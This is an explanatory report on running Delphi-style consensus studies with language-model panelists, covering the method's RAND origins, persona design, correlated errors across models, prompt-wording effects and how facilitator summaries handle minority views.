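# Delphi-style consensus with panels of language-model experts

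## The Delphi method and its use with language models

The Delphi method pools the opinions of a group of experts without bringing them into one room. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. A facilitator summarises the answers, sends the summary back without names, and invites everyone to revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the facilitator reports a group answer, usually the median, and how far the experts still differ. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, devised the method in the 1950s for military estimates. It later spread to technology forecasting, medical guidelines and public policy.

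Since 2023, researchers have also run Delphi rounds with language models as the experts. Some of these panels answer moral and policy questions, which have no answer key. Answers on a Delphi panel usually converge from one round to the next. With both human and language-model panels, it is hard to tell whether the answers converged because a panelist gave a better reason or because panelists copied the group.

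### Origins at RAND

In RAND's first Delphi study, experts took the viewpoint of a Soviet war planner. They had to pick the best industrial targets in the United States and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a given amount. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) explains that the alternative was a computer model almost too large for the machines of the time, and that its results would still have depended mostly on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the repeated rounds with feedback in 1953 and published an account a decade later. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) states that the purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

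Few people outside defence noticed the Delphi method until 1964, when T. J. Gordon and Helmer used it to forecast science and technology ten to fifty years ahead. Their respondents proposed future developments in areas such as automation and space, then estimated the year by which each had an even chance of happening. Industry took up the method quickly. Linstone and Turoff estimated that there were hundreds of Delphi studies by 1969 and perhaps thousands by 1974.

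### The four features and the trouble with committees

The Delphi method is best understood as a reaction against committees. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, complained that the person who talks most tends to determine a committee's opinion, and that studies had found no significant link between that kind of influence and competence. Dalkey also objected that committees favor compromise and that much of what their members say is irrelevant or redundant, which he called noise. Murray Turoff, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, added that people hesitate to contradict a superior, abandon a position they have taken in public, or raise an idea that might turn out to be idiotic.

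Delphi has four features that address these problems: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical group answer. Dalkey counted three, treating the rounds as part of the feedback, while *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists rounds and feedback separately. Anonymity reduces a dominant speaker's influence because nobody knows whose opinion is whose. It also makes it easier for panelists to change their minds, which they can do in later rounds.

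Controlled feedback keeps out noise by showing panelists only what the facilitator passes on, typically the median and the interquartile range (IQR), the range covered by the middle half of the answers. In the standard RAND exercise, panelists whose answers fell well outside that range had to justify them. The facilitator circulated the justifications, then collected and circulated counter-arguments. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a sequence of four questionnaires that follows this procedure.

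Panelists don't have to agree for a Delphi exercise to finish, because the group's answer can be calculated as a median however divided they are. Dalkey regarded a spread of opinion in the last round as the normal outcome. Studies that declare "consensus" once agreement passes some threshold have moved away from this approach.

RAND tested the procedure on students, using almanac questions whose answers the experimenters knew but the students could only estimate, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five answered twenty questions, half by structured discussion and half by four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the discussion group's answer was closer on 7. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, conceded that this result was not statistically significant by itself and relied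 on other experiments that also favored questionnaires.

It was harder to establish why the answers converged. Dalkey wrote that social pressure, the transfer of information, and thinking again were all clearly at work. To separate these causes, two RAND colleagues asked a control group of 11 people to reassess their answers without feedback. Dalkey found that on all but two of twenty questions, this group converged about as much as the group with feedback, and it was just as accurate. Two later experiments gave different results. In one, a group that re-estimated without feedback improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. In the other, a group without feedback improved on four and got worse on seven, but after Dalkey's team supplied feedback, it improved on nine and got worse on five. These numbers are small and leave the role of feedback unsettled, even for questions with known answers.

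### From forecasts to questions of value

By the late 1960s, organisations were also using Delphi for questions about what goals they ought to pursue, for instance by asking managers to divide 100 points among possible objectives. Such questions may never have an answer, unlike almanac questions, which already have one, and forecasts, which eventually will. Organisations used Delphi this way because policy decisions need value judgments as well as factual ones, and respondents proved willing to supply both and to accept the pooled result.

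Dalkey saw the difficulty and offered a cautious defence. A company's leaders who have drawn up a list of objectives would not accept that any other list is just as good, so they must presume that theirs is in some sense correct. Under that weak assumption, the statistical argument for pooling still applies: the median is at least as likely to be near the correct answer as half the panelists are. Dalkey proposed three tests of the assumption: individual answers should not scatter as if they could be anything, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar judgments and move in the same direction.

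All three tests are limited because they measure patterns of agreement. A panel of imitators would easily pass the second, and two panels with the same prejudice would pass the third. Dalkey also mentioned in a footnote some evidence that people hardly converge when they say how they personally feel about a question.

Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 and described it in print in 1970. It looks for the strongest opposing positions on a policy issue and leaves the decision to whoever has to make it because, as Turoff argued in Linstone and Turoff's book, such issues have "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". The panel first defines the issue, lists the options and takes initial positions. The facilitator then collects the reasons behind each disagreement, and the panelists rate those reasons before rating the options again. They rate options separately for desirability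 and feasibility, and arguments for importance and for confidence that they are valid. Turoff let panelists withhold judgment but allowed no neutral rating, because a neutral answer carries little information in a policy dispute.

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 human specialists on European AI regulation over two rounds. Using separate scales, the panel rated some policies, such as greater citizen participation, as desirable but improbable, a gap that a single score for support would have hidden. The study also departed from the usual procedure because panelists received only general findings from the first round, and some people joined in the second. By Turoff's standard, a panel that ends divided has succeeded if it records the reasons for the division.

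### One round with five simulated panelists

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and, for chatbots, train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. To create a panelist, a researcher uses the prompt to assign the model a role, or persona, such as "care ethicist". In this report, the base model is the model that plays the role, though elsewhere the term often means a model before its chatbot training. One base model can play every panelist.

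Changing the base model can affect answers more than changing the persona. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), one model labeling utterances under different personas gave more similar labels than different models did under the same persona. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Near zero, a model gives almost the same output each time it gets the same prompt.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a design for estimating risks with simulated experts, puts the arrangement in one line:

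$$\hat{q}_j^{(r)} = \mathcal{M}(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)})$$

In round *r*, panelist *j*'s answer is the output of the model *M* given the question *Q*, the evidence *E*, the panelist's persona *π* and the feedback *F* from the previous round. The first round has no feedback.

Suppose a panel is asked to rate whether a city should close its centre to private cars, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The researcher's software sends five separate prompts. Each prompt explains the Delphi process, describes the persona, gives the question and any evidence, and specifies the reply format. Each reply contains a rating and a written reason. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

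| Persona | First rating | Reason returned | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientist | 6 | Lower emissions and cleaner air | 6 |
| Transport economist | 6 | Buses run faster on clear streets | 5 |
| Urban planner | 5 | Frees space for housing and trees | 5 |
| Shopkeeper | 4 | More people on foot, but harder deliveries | 4 |
| Disability advocate | 2 | Some residents cannot get about without a car | 3 |

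The facilitator now prepares the feedback. Ordinary code can calculate the median, which is 5, and the IQR, which is 2 because the middle half of the ratings runs from 4 to 6. Another call to a language model summarizes the main arguments for a higher rating, the main arguments for a lower one, and any common ground, without attributing them to individual panelists. Each panelist's next prompt contains this summary and asks for a revised rating and reason. In the example, the median stays at 5 and the IQR falls to 1.

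The panel has converged, but the numbers alone are not enough to tell why. The disability advocate's new reason might be that permits for disabled drivers would meet part of the objection. The economist's might be little more than that the median was 5, which would be herding, a move toward the group's answer because others hold it. The written reasons only partly help to distinguish these cases, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a change whatever caused it.

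Unlike a human panelist, a language model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the software includes it in the new prompt. The formula above has no separate term for the panelist's own earlier answer. If the designer leaves that answer out, the second rating is hardly a revision, because the model is responding to a new prompt that contains the group's median but not its own first rating.

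### Debate and repeated polling

Researchers often describe two other procedures in similar language. One is multi-agent debate, in which models exchange their full answers and respond to each other directly, usually without a facilitator or anonymity. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, two human experts labelled a set of utterances, disagreed on 336 of them, and later settled each disagreement. The researchers gave each expert's original label to a separate copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had the two copies argue for up to ten rounds to reach one decision. The copies reached the experts' eventual answer about half the time, and adding personas did not help.

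Open discussion can also produce far more agreement among models than among people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and built a matching group of models for each, starting every model from one participant's initial answer. Across the 98 groups compared, the models' rate of full consensus was higher than the humans' by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. The gap was just as large when Shao matched the groups for participation, to account for the fact that about a fifth of the people never posted while the models almost always did. The models' consensus did not track whether they were right. The study did not use the Delphi method, and anonymous summaries might widen or narrow the gap.

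Repeated polling removes the interaction altogether. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, put medical dilemmas to a range of models, running ten sessions per condition and clearing the conversation each time so that every session stood for a new participant. Individual models often gave the same answer in most of their sessions. Ten matching answers of that kind look like a strong majority, but they are closer to one opinion counted ten times. Across different models the picture can reverse: *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) polled several models under identical expert personas, with no feedback between runs, and found that they rarely gave similar answers. (The moral-judgment model named "Delphi", which its developers trained on crowd-sourced moral judgments, is a different thing and involves no panel.)

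### Why researchers simulate the panel

The first trials, in 2023, were modest. In one, ChatGPT played a moderator and five panelists discussing chatbots in sports rehabilitation. In another, researchers tested ChatGPT on separate parts of a Delphi study, such as rating scenarios and imitating a particular human expert, and concluded that it could add perspectives to a panel but could not replace individual experts. AI-Delphi, another early design, had models imitate well-known thinkers.

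Fuller versions followed in 2025. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* replaced the human experts with generated text throughout. The same month, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used a simulated panel to help judge safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026), models filled every role, including the facilitator's.

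The argument for using language models in Delphi studies starts with the labour that human panels require. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* cites studies with more than 100 participants and drop-out rates above 90 percent in some. The facilitator also has to condense many written comments and can bias the result in doing so. A simulated panelist costs little, replies quickly and never drops out. Using a model as the facilitator removes the labour of condensing comments, though its summaries can still slant what the panel receives.

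Language models don't tire, and this has already changed the Delphi procedure. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* runs a fixed number of rounds whether or not the panel agrees, and bases its follow-up questions on the average answers instead of the most controversial ones. Fixing the number of rounds suits a policy Delphi well enough, but basing questions on average answers discards the disputes that a policy Delphi is meant to explore.

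Repeatability is the other attraction, but it is easy to overrate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used a panel of 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, all played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and counts reproducibility among the benefits. A second researcher could run the same prompts and expect much the same forecasts. But that would not test the reliability Dalkey wanted from a Delphi study, which was that another analyst using the same approach and different experts should arrive at similar results.

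## Choosing the panel and asking the first question

The organiser of a Delphi study has to choose the panelists and write the questions before the study can produce any feedback. Human experts have different training and experience, but the organiser has to check whether simulated experts differ in ways that matter.

### Three kinds of panel

*AI-Delphi* (Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of panel. An "Iconic Minds" panel imitates well-known thinkers, such as the economist Thomas Piketty and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, using what the model learned about them in training. A "Persona Panel" consists of invented professionals, each with a written profile of their education, career and field. In a "Digital Oracle" panel, each member is a different base model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An organiser can also combine these designs, for example by giving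 each base model its own persona.

Nóbrega and colleagues ran only the Iconic Minds version, using GPT-4 Turbo for every panelist. Their first study reused a questionnaire on the future of work that the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation, had already put to human experts. They changed the period it covered from 2020–2050 to 2030–2060 and asked ChatGPT to name three prominent people in each of six fields, which gave them 18 panelists. They fixed the number of rounds at two. One question was what share of the world could be unemployed in 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060. After feedback, the standard deviation of the answers fell from 2.3 to 1.9 percentage points for 2030 and from 5.9 to 4.4 for 2060.

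The simulated panel's average forecast rose from about 12 percent in 2030 to 22 percent in 2050, while the human panel's rose from 16 to 24 percent. Nóbrega and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the two series. That is weak evidence that the panels agree, because the two studies share only three of the questionnaire's dates, and almost any two steadily rising series correlate strongly over three points. The panels' ratings of possible remedies for unemployment are a better comparison. Both ranked the remedies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.75, though the simulated experts were more optimistic. Even this result needs some caution, because the human study was already public and GPT-4 Turbo's training data may have included it.

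In the second study, 15 simulated experts rated three scenarios for Brazilian higher education, again over two rounds. In one scenario, universities adopt technology widely, prepare their professors well, and improve. In another, they adopt it just as widely, but teaching gets worse. All 15 panelists rated both of these scenarios "probable" in both rounds, which Nóbrega and colleagues treat as consensus from the start. But the two scenarios predict opposite outcomes for teaching, and it is hard to imagine 15 human education specialists all giving them the same rating.

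The panel had room to revise its ratings only for the slow-adoption scenario. That scenario's average rating rose from 3.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, and the standard deviation fell from 0.7 to 0.5. Every panelist who had answered "improbable" moved up to "neutral", and none lowered their rating.

### What one expert's approval can show

Nelson Maculan Filho, one of the 15 real experts, compared each answer GPT-4 Turbo had given in his name with what he would have said himself, and agreed with about 85 percent of them. This result was better than that of the 2023 attempt to imitate a particular expert. It shows that a model can use public information alone to write answers that a real academic will mostly accept.

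Maculan's acceptance of 85 percent of the answers doesn't show that the persona was responsible. Nóbrega and colleagues don't report comparing these answers with those of the other 14 personas or of GPT-4 Turbo without a persona, and he might have accepted 85 percent of those too. On two of the three scenarios, the personas gave identical probability ratings, so he could not have told them apart by their ratings. Reading an answer before forming one's own also makes it easier to agree with. A harder test would be to collect the expert's own answers first and then check which of the 15 personas came closest.

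A close match on first answers would also not show whether the real Maculan would have changed his mind at the same points as the simulated one. Nóbrega and colleagues accept that a single validation cannot support general claims. They also compared the personas' answers with the real experts' articles and interviews and found strong similarities, but a model trained on such texts would probably give similar answers anyway.

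### Why fifty personas are not fifty experts

A panel can be diverse without being independent. It is diverse if its members give different answers, and independent if one member's mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make it too. Nóbrega and colleagues argue that a single model can play the whole panel without losing either property, because the personas differ in discipline and in how they reason. But a prompt that begins "you are an epidemiologist" changes what the model emphasises and how it writes without adding any knowledge. If the base model has a fact wrong, or tends to underrate some consideration, its epidemiologist and its economist are both likely to repeat the error.

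Statisticians can put a number on this loss. Suppose each of *n* panelists gives an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two panelists have an average correlation of *r*. The variance of the panel's average is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

If the errors were independent, *r* would be zero and the variance would be σ²/*n*. The correlated panel is therefore only as precise as an independent panel of size

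$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If 50 personas have a correlation *r* of 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the effective panel size is 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or 1.96, about the same as two independent experts. Five personas would already be worth 1.67, and adding more could never take the panel past 2, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* ran its 50 virtual experts on a single small model, so its panel needs some such discount, though the right value of *r* may not be 0.5.

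Giving panelists more detailed personas does little to diversify their opinions. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) put 100 contested, open-ended questions to seven models, using the same 20 personas at four levels of detail, from one sentence naming an occupation to a biography of about 150 words. Yao then extracted the separate opinions from each answer and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in diversity over having no persona. Adding details such as age, race and location did not reliably increase diversity, and on three models it reduced it. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made almost no difference.

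More personas widened the range of opinions. When Yao divided the 20 people into four groups, between 59 and 82 percent of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another. Some of that difference is noise, since random halves of the answers given without a persona also differed by about 30 percent. Still, an organiser would do better to write 20 short roles than five long biographies.

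Panelists can raise many different points and still reach the same verdict. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, created 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had eight models use them to rate 131 ethical scenarios from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, all 1,144 personas gave the same rating on 17 of the scenarios. Other models spread their ratings much more widely, but a persona's political ideology explained no more than 0.5 percent of the variation in moral ratings on any of the eight. An organiser who seats a conservative and a liberal for balance therefore cannot assume that they will rate a moral question differently. The study tested mostly small and medium-sized open models and none of the leading proprietary ones, where the problem may be milder. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that even when playing 50 personas based on real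 participants, models varied their answers less than humans did in a game that rewarded them for differing.

Personas built around a moral theory seem to disagree more. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote five: a utilitarian (who looks at welfare), a deontologist (duties), a virtue ethicist (character), a care ethicist (relationships) and a contractualist (principles that nobody could reasonably reject). They gave these personas two versions of each of 657 ambiguous dilemmas. In 218 of the dilemmas, at least one persona favoured the same outcome in both versions while another favoured the opposite outcome in both. This makes theory-based personas a sensible choice for a moral panel, although the organiser has then decided in advance what the panel will disagree about.

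### How independent different base models are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several base models does not ensure that a panel's errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one pair. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

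People are not fully independent either. Across three datasets, Kohli found effective panel sizes of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been reasonable minority readings.

The problem persists in more recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two chatbot responses and checked their choices against reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56. On a dataset about safety, where the choice is closer to a value judgment, their accuracy fell to 71 percent and the correlation was 0.60.

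| Panel | Seats | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompt formats each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

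The stronger models shared more of their errors than the weaker ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had reported the same pattern in an earlier set of models. In that study, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty to test whether strong models fail together only because the hardest questions defeat them all. The correlation among leading models hardly changed on their main dataset. However, they measured difficulty by how the small models performed, which may miss whatever makes a question hard for a large one.

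Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3 percent, with an effective size of only 1.4. On the safety dataset, the 11-model panel's majority vote was more accurate than that of those three, at 71.3 percent against 68.0 percent. A larger effective size doesn't guarantee a more accurate panel, because it measures how much separate information the panel contains, and some of that information can be poor.

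Shared errors are especially dangerous in a Delphi process because it reports the group's answer back to its members. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. On about one question in seven, then, the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, and a Delphi summary would have presented the correct answer as an outlier.

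### How alike their moral answers are

Estimating the effective panel size requires counting the models' errors, which researchers can't do for a moral question without an answer key. They can measure only how often the models agree. The models could agree because they share a bias, or because most reasonable judges would give the same answer.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected both verdicts and reasons from human annotators and several models on 500 short moral items. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on 91.2 percent of verdicts, compared with 88.1 percent for the human annotators. When people or models judged an everyday act to be wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles to explain why, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap was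 0.69 between models and 0.42 between people. That could matter more to a Delphi panel than the similar verdicts, because feedback is supposed to give panelists reasons they had not considered, and these models mostly began with the same ones.

Famous dilemmas also produce agreement. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight models whether Heinz, a man who cannot afford the drug that would save his wife, should steal it. All eight said yes. Seven would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, and the eighth declined to choose. They split over which of nine people to leave out of a lifeboat, with four choosing the artist, three the grandmother and one a sailor. Neuman and colleagues warn that models may be repeating well-known discussions of such cases, which makes textbook dilemmas a poor guide to how a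 panel would handle a new one.

There is also evidence of real moral differences between models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers gave systematically different weight to basic moral concerns, though it used a small sample of questions and responses. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge everyday conflicts posted on the internet, and any two of them agreed on only 63 to 77 percent of cases. Those cases were long and messy and allowed five verdicts, whereas Machidon and colleagues used short items that mostly allowed two. A mixed panel may therefore disagree about plenty if the organiser chooses messy cases with several possible verdicts.

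### Wording the first question

The organiser treats the first-round answers as the panelists' starting positions and measures all later movement from them. This works only if the answers don't depend heavily on how the organiser phrased the question.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways while keeping the conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the core conflict intact in every one. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one. They could also decline to give a verdict. The researchers ran each original post three times, took each model's most common verdict as its baseline, and counted how often a change in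 presentation changed the verdict.

| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial detail altered, added or removed | 7.5% |
| Sentence added to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Story retold from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
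| No verdict requested, only open-ended advice | 55.0% |

For comparison, when the models judged an unchanged post three times, their verdicts differed 8.3 percent of the time. Trivial edits therefore had no visible effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, but retelling the story clearly had one, even though it added no moral information.

A change of verdict can be reasonable. Some of the added sentences contained evidence that a sensible judge might take into account, such as an admission that the narrator had reacted this way before. Others only affected how the narrator came across. One narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea despite her anxiety. When the researchers replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. Background material for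 a moral panel needs the same scrutiny as the question itself, because both its facts and its tone can change the answers.

Simulated Delphi panels usually ask for both a rating and a reason, so the order in which the model gives them matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for the explanation first changed more than a fifth of verdicts and led the models to spread the blame more widely. The 55 percent figure for open-ended advice is less certain, because another model had to sort the free text into verdicts, and two human annotators doing the same job agreed on only 66 percent of a sample. Models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier, changing 19.4 percent of their verdicts across the variations in instructions.

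A question can also favour one outcome by making it the result of doing nothing. Lee and colleagues used their 218 contested dilemmas to test for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing whatever the result. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering by the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

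Lee and colleagues tested eight models without personas. The models answered "no" to both versions in between 6 and 55 percent of the dilemmas, and larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but answered "yes" to both versions more often than any other model, in 23 percent of cases. These rates are higher than usual because the researchers had selected dilemmas on which their ethical personas disagreed. The average rate of double "no" answers was about 30 percent on the selected dilemmas and 17 percent on a random sample from the full set. But contested dilemmas are the ones an organiser is most likely to bring to a moral panel.

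If a whole panel answered the deer question this way, it would unanimously oppose killing the deer or unanimously favour letting the friend kill it, depending on which version the organiser had chosen. Adding panelists would not help, because the wording biases all of them in the same direction and averaging does not remove a shared bias. Asking both versions would reveal the problem.

Asking a model to reconsider is a less reliable fix. When Lee and colleagues had models give a tentative answer, argue against it and answer again, omission bias increased on average. It fell when the models stated a moral principle and then applied it, though some of the improvement came from models that switched to answering "yes" both times.

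The rating scale can also hide differences. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) estimated the preferred answers of nearly 40 earlier models to five broad moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to restrict people's freedom for the good of society. Most were close to the middle of a scale from 0 to 5. The simulated education experts in *AI-Delphi* mostly rated the improvement of Brazilian universities "neutral" for desirability, which is an odd view for education specialists. Turoff's rule against neutral ratings seems even more useful when the panelists are language models. A scale with more points may also help, because panelists who all give the same answer in the first round can't converge any further in the second.

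Unstable first answers make the second round harder to interpret. The second-round prompt is longer than the first and gives different instructions, so some panelists might change their verdicts even if the group's answers did not influence them. An organiser can check for this by running a control panel whose second prompt has the same layout but omits the group's answers, much as RAND asked a group of people to reconsider without feedback.

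## Anonymous feedback between rounds

After the first round, the facilitator combines the panelists' ratings and written reasons into one document for the whole panel. The panelists never see each other's full answers, so a point the facilitator leaves out cannot influence anyone else.

### What the facilitator does

In *Scalable Delphi*, the facilitator, which the study calls a mediator, receives the estimates and rationales without the panelists' identities. It is prompted to write a neutral summary that doesn't recommend any value.

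An answer can reveal who wrote it even after the name is removed. In one of its studies, *Scalable Delphi* found that 19 percent of GPT-5.1's rationales and 10 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's mentioned the panelist's own role or background, while none of the human experts' did. A facilitator that copies such comments word for word reveals the persona. Rewriting them avoids this, but the facilitator may change their meaning.

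Panelists in human studies usually see their own earlier answer next to the group's. For example, the second questionnaire in *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse* showed each panelist their previous score for every item, along with the panel's median, its IQR and a summary of the comments, including dissenting ones. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* explains that panelists may need this reminder because weeks can pass between rounds. A language model needs the reminder even when rounds are seconds apart. *Scalable Delphi* reran human studies with simulated panels and kept each panelist's conversation history so that the model could refer to its earlier estimates.

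The facilitator also has to decide whose answers to combine. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes clinical trials should measure, warns that pooling everyone's scores hides differences between groups such as patients and health professionals. The pooled result depends on how many members of each group are on the panel. The organiser of a simulated panel sets those proportions by writing the personas. If the panel has four economists and one care ethicist, a single median mostly reflects the economists' answers.

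### Numbers, reasons or both

The disability advocate in the earlier example first rated the car ban 2 out of 7. Suppose the facilitator reports only that the median rating was 5 and that the middle half of ratings ran from 4 to 6. The advocate learns that most of the panel disagrees, but not why. If the advocate then gives a higher rating, another panelist's argument cannot be the cause, so the advocate either reconsidered or moved toward the group.

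If the facilitator returns only reasons, the advocate reads that buses would run faster and that the city would gain space for trees, but does not learn how many panelists think so. The advocate can then no longer raise its rating in response to the median, although it may still guess the majority view from a long list of arguments on one side. Returning both numbers and reasons gives panelists more information but makes it harder for the researcher to tell which changed their minds. To find out, the researcher would have to run the same panel under each format, since the format can also affect how often models abandon their first answer.

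Even a single number reported back to the panel can act as an anchor that draws later judgments toward it, especially if respondents find it credible, so the choice of statistic matters. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* gave panelists a rounded mean in two studies on cancer because it was easy to understand. In the third, on breast reconstruction, panelists saw the percentage of people who had rated an item from 7 to 9, which showed disagreement between groups more clearly.

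Written reasons are harder to handle consistently. Some facilitators of human panels circulate every comment, while others circulate only those from people who gave unusually high or low ratings. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of published studies, notes that researchers often don't analyse free-text answers systematically. A language model can at least apply the same instructions to every comment in every round.

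Simulated panelists mention the feedback in their rationales far more often than people do. In the *Scalable Delphi* analysis, about half of each model's rationales cited the panel's mean or other feedback, compared with 0.6 percent of the human experts' rationales. First-round rationales had no feedback to cite, so nearly all of the models' second-round rationales must have mentioned it. This doesn't prove that the models relied on feedback more, because the human experts' estimates also moved toward the group's mean, even though their rationales rarely mentioned the feedback.

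### How a summary loses or invents an opinion

Language models tend to summarise common opinions better than unusual ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on two sets of 1,000 opinions from people in the United States, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions in each set, and a smaller model trained on human ratings scored how well the summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

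All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content, whoever held them, scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the rest on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. These differences are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. A Delphi facilitator also has far fewer opinions to condense, which should make omissions less likely. But if a facilitator overlooks the one dissenter on a panel of five, the feedback leaves out a fifth of the panel.

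*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) attributes the neglect of minority views partly to systems that treat frequency as a sign of importance. The length of the material can also be a problem. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* built its follow-up questions from average answers partly because language models handle very long texts poorly.

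A minority reason can also disappear before the facilitator sees it. In one *Scalable Delphi* exercise, panelists estimated the average ransom criminals would collect from an AI-assisted ransomware attack. The briefing put the chance that a victim pays at 30 percent and the average payment at $550,000. The researchers wanted the average among victims who pay, but the question could also mean the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing. That average is about $165,000. On a five-member panel played by Claude Opus 4.1, four panelists started from $165,000 and one started from $550,000, the figure the human experts had started from.

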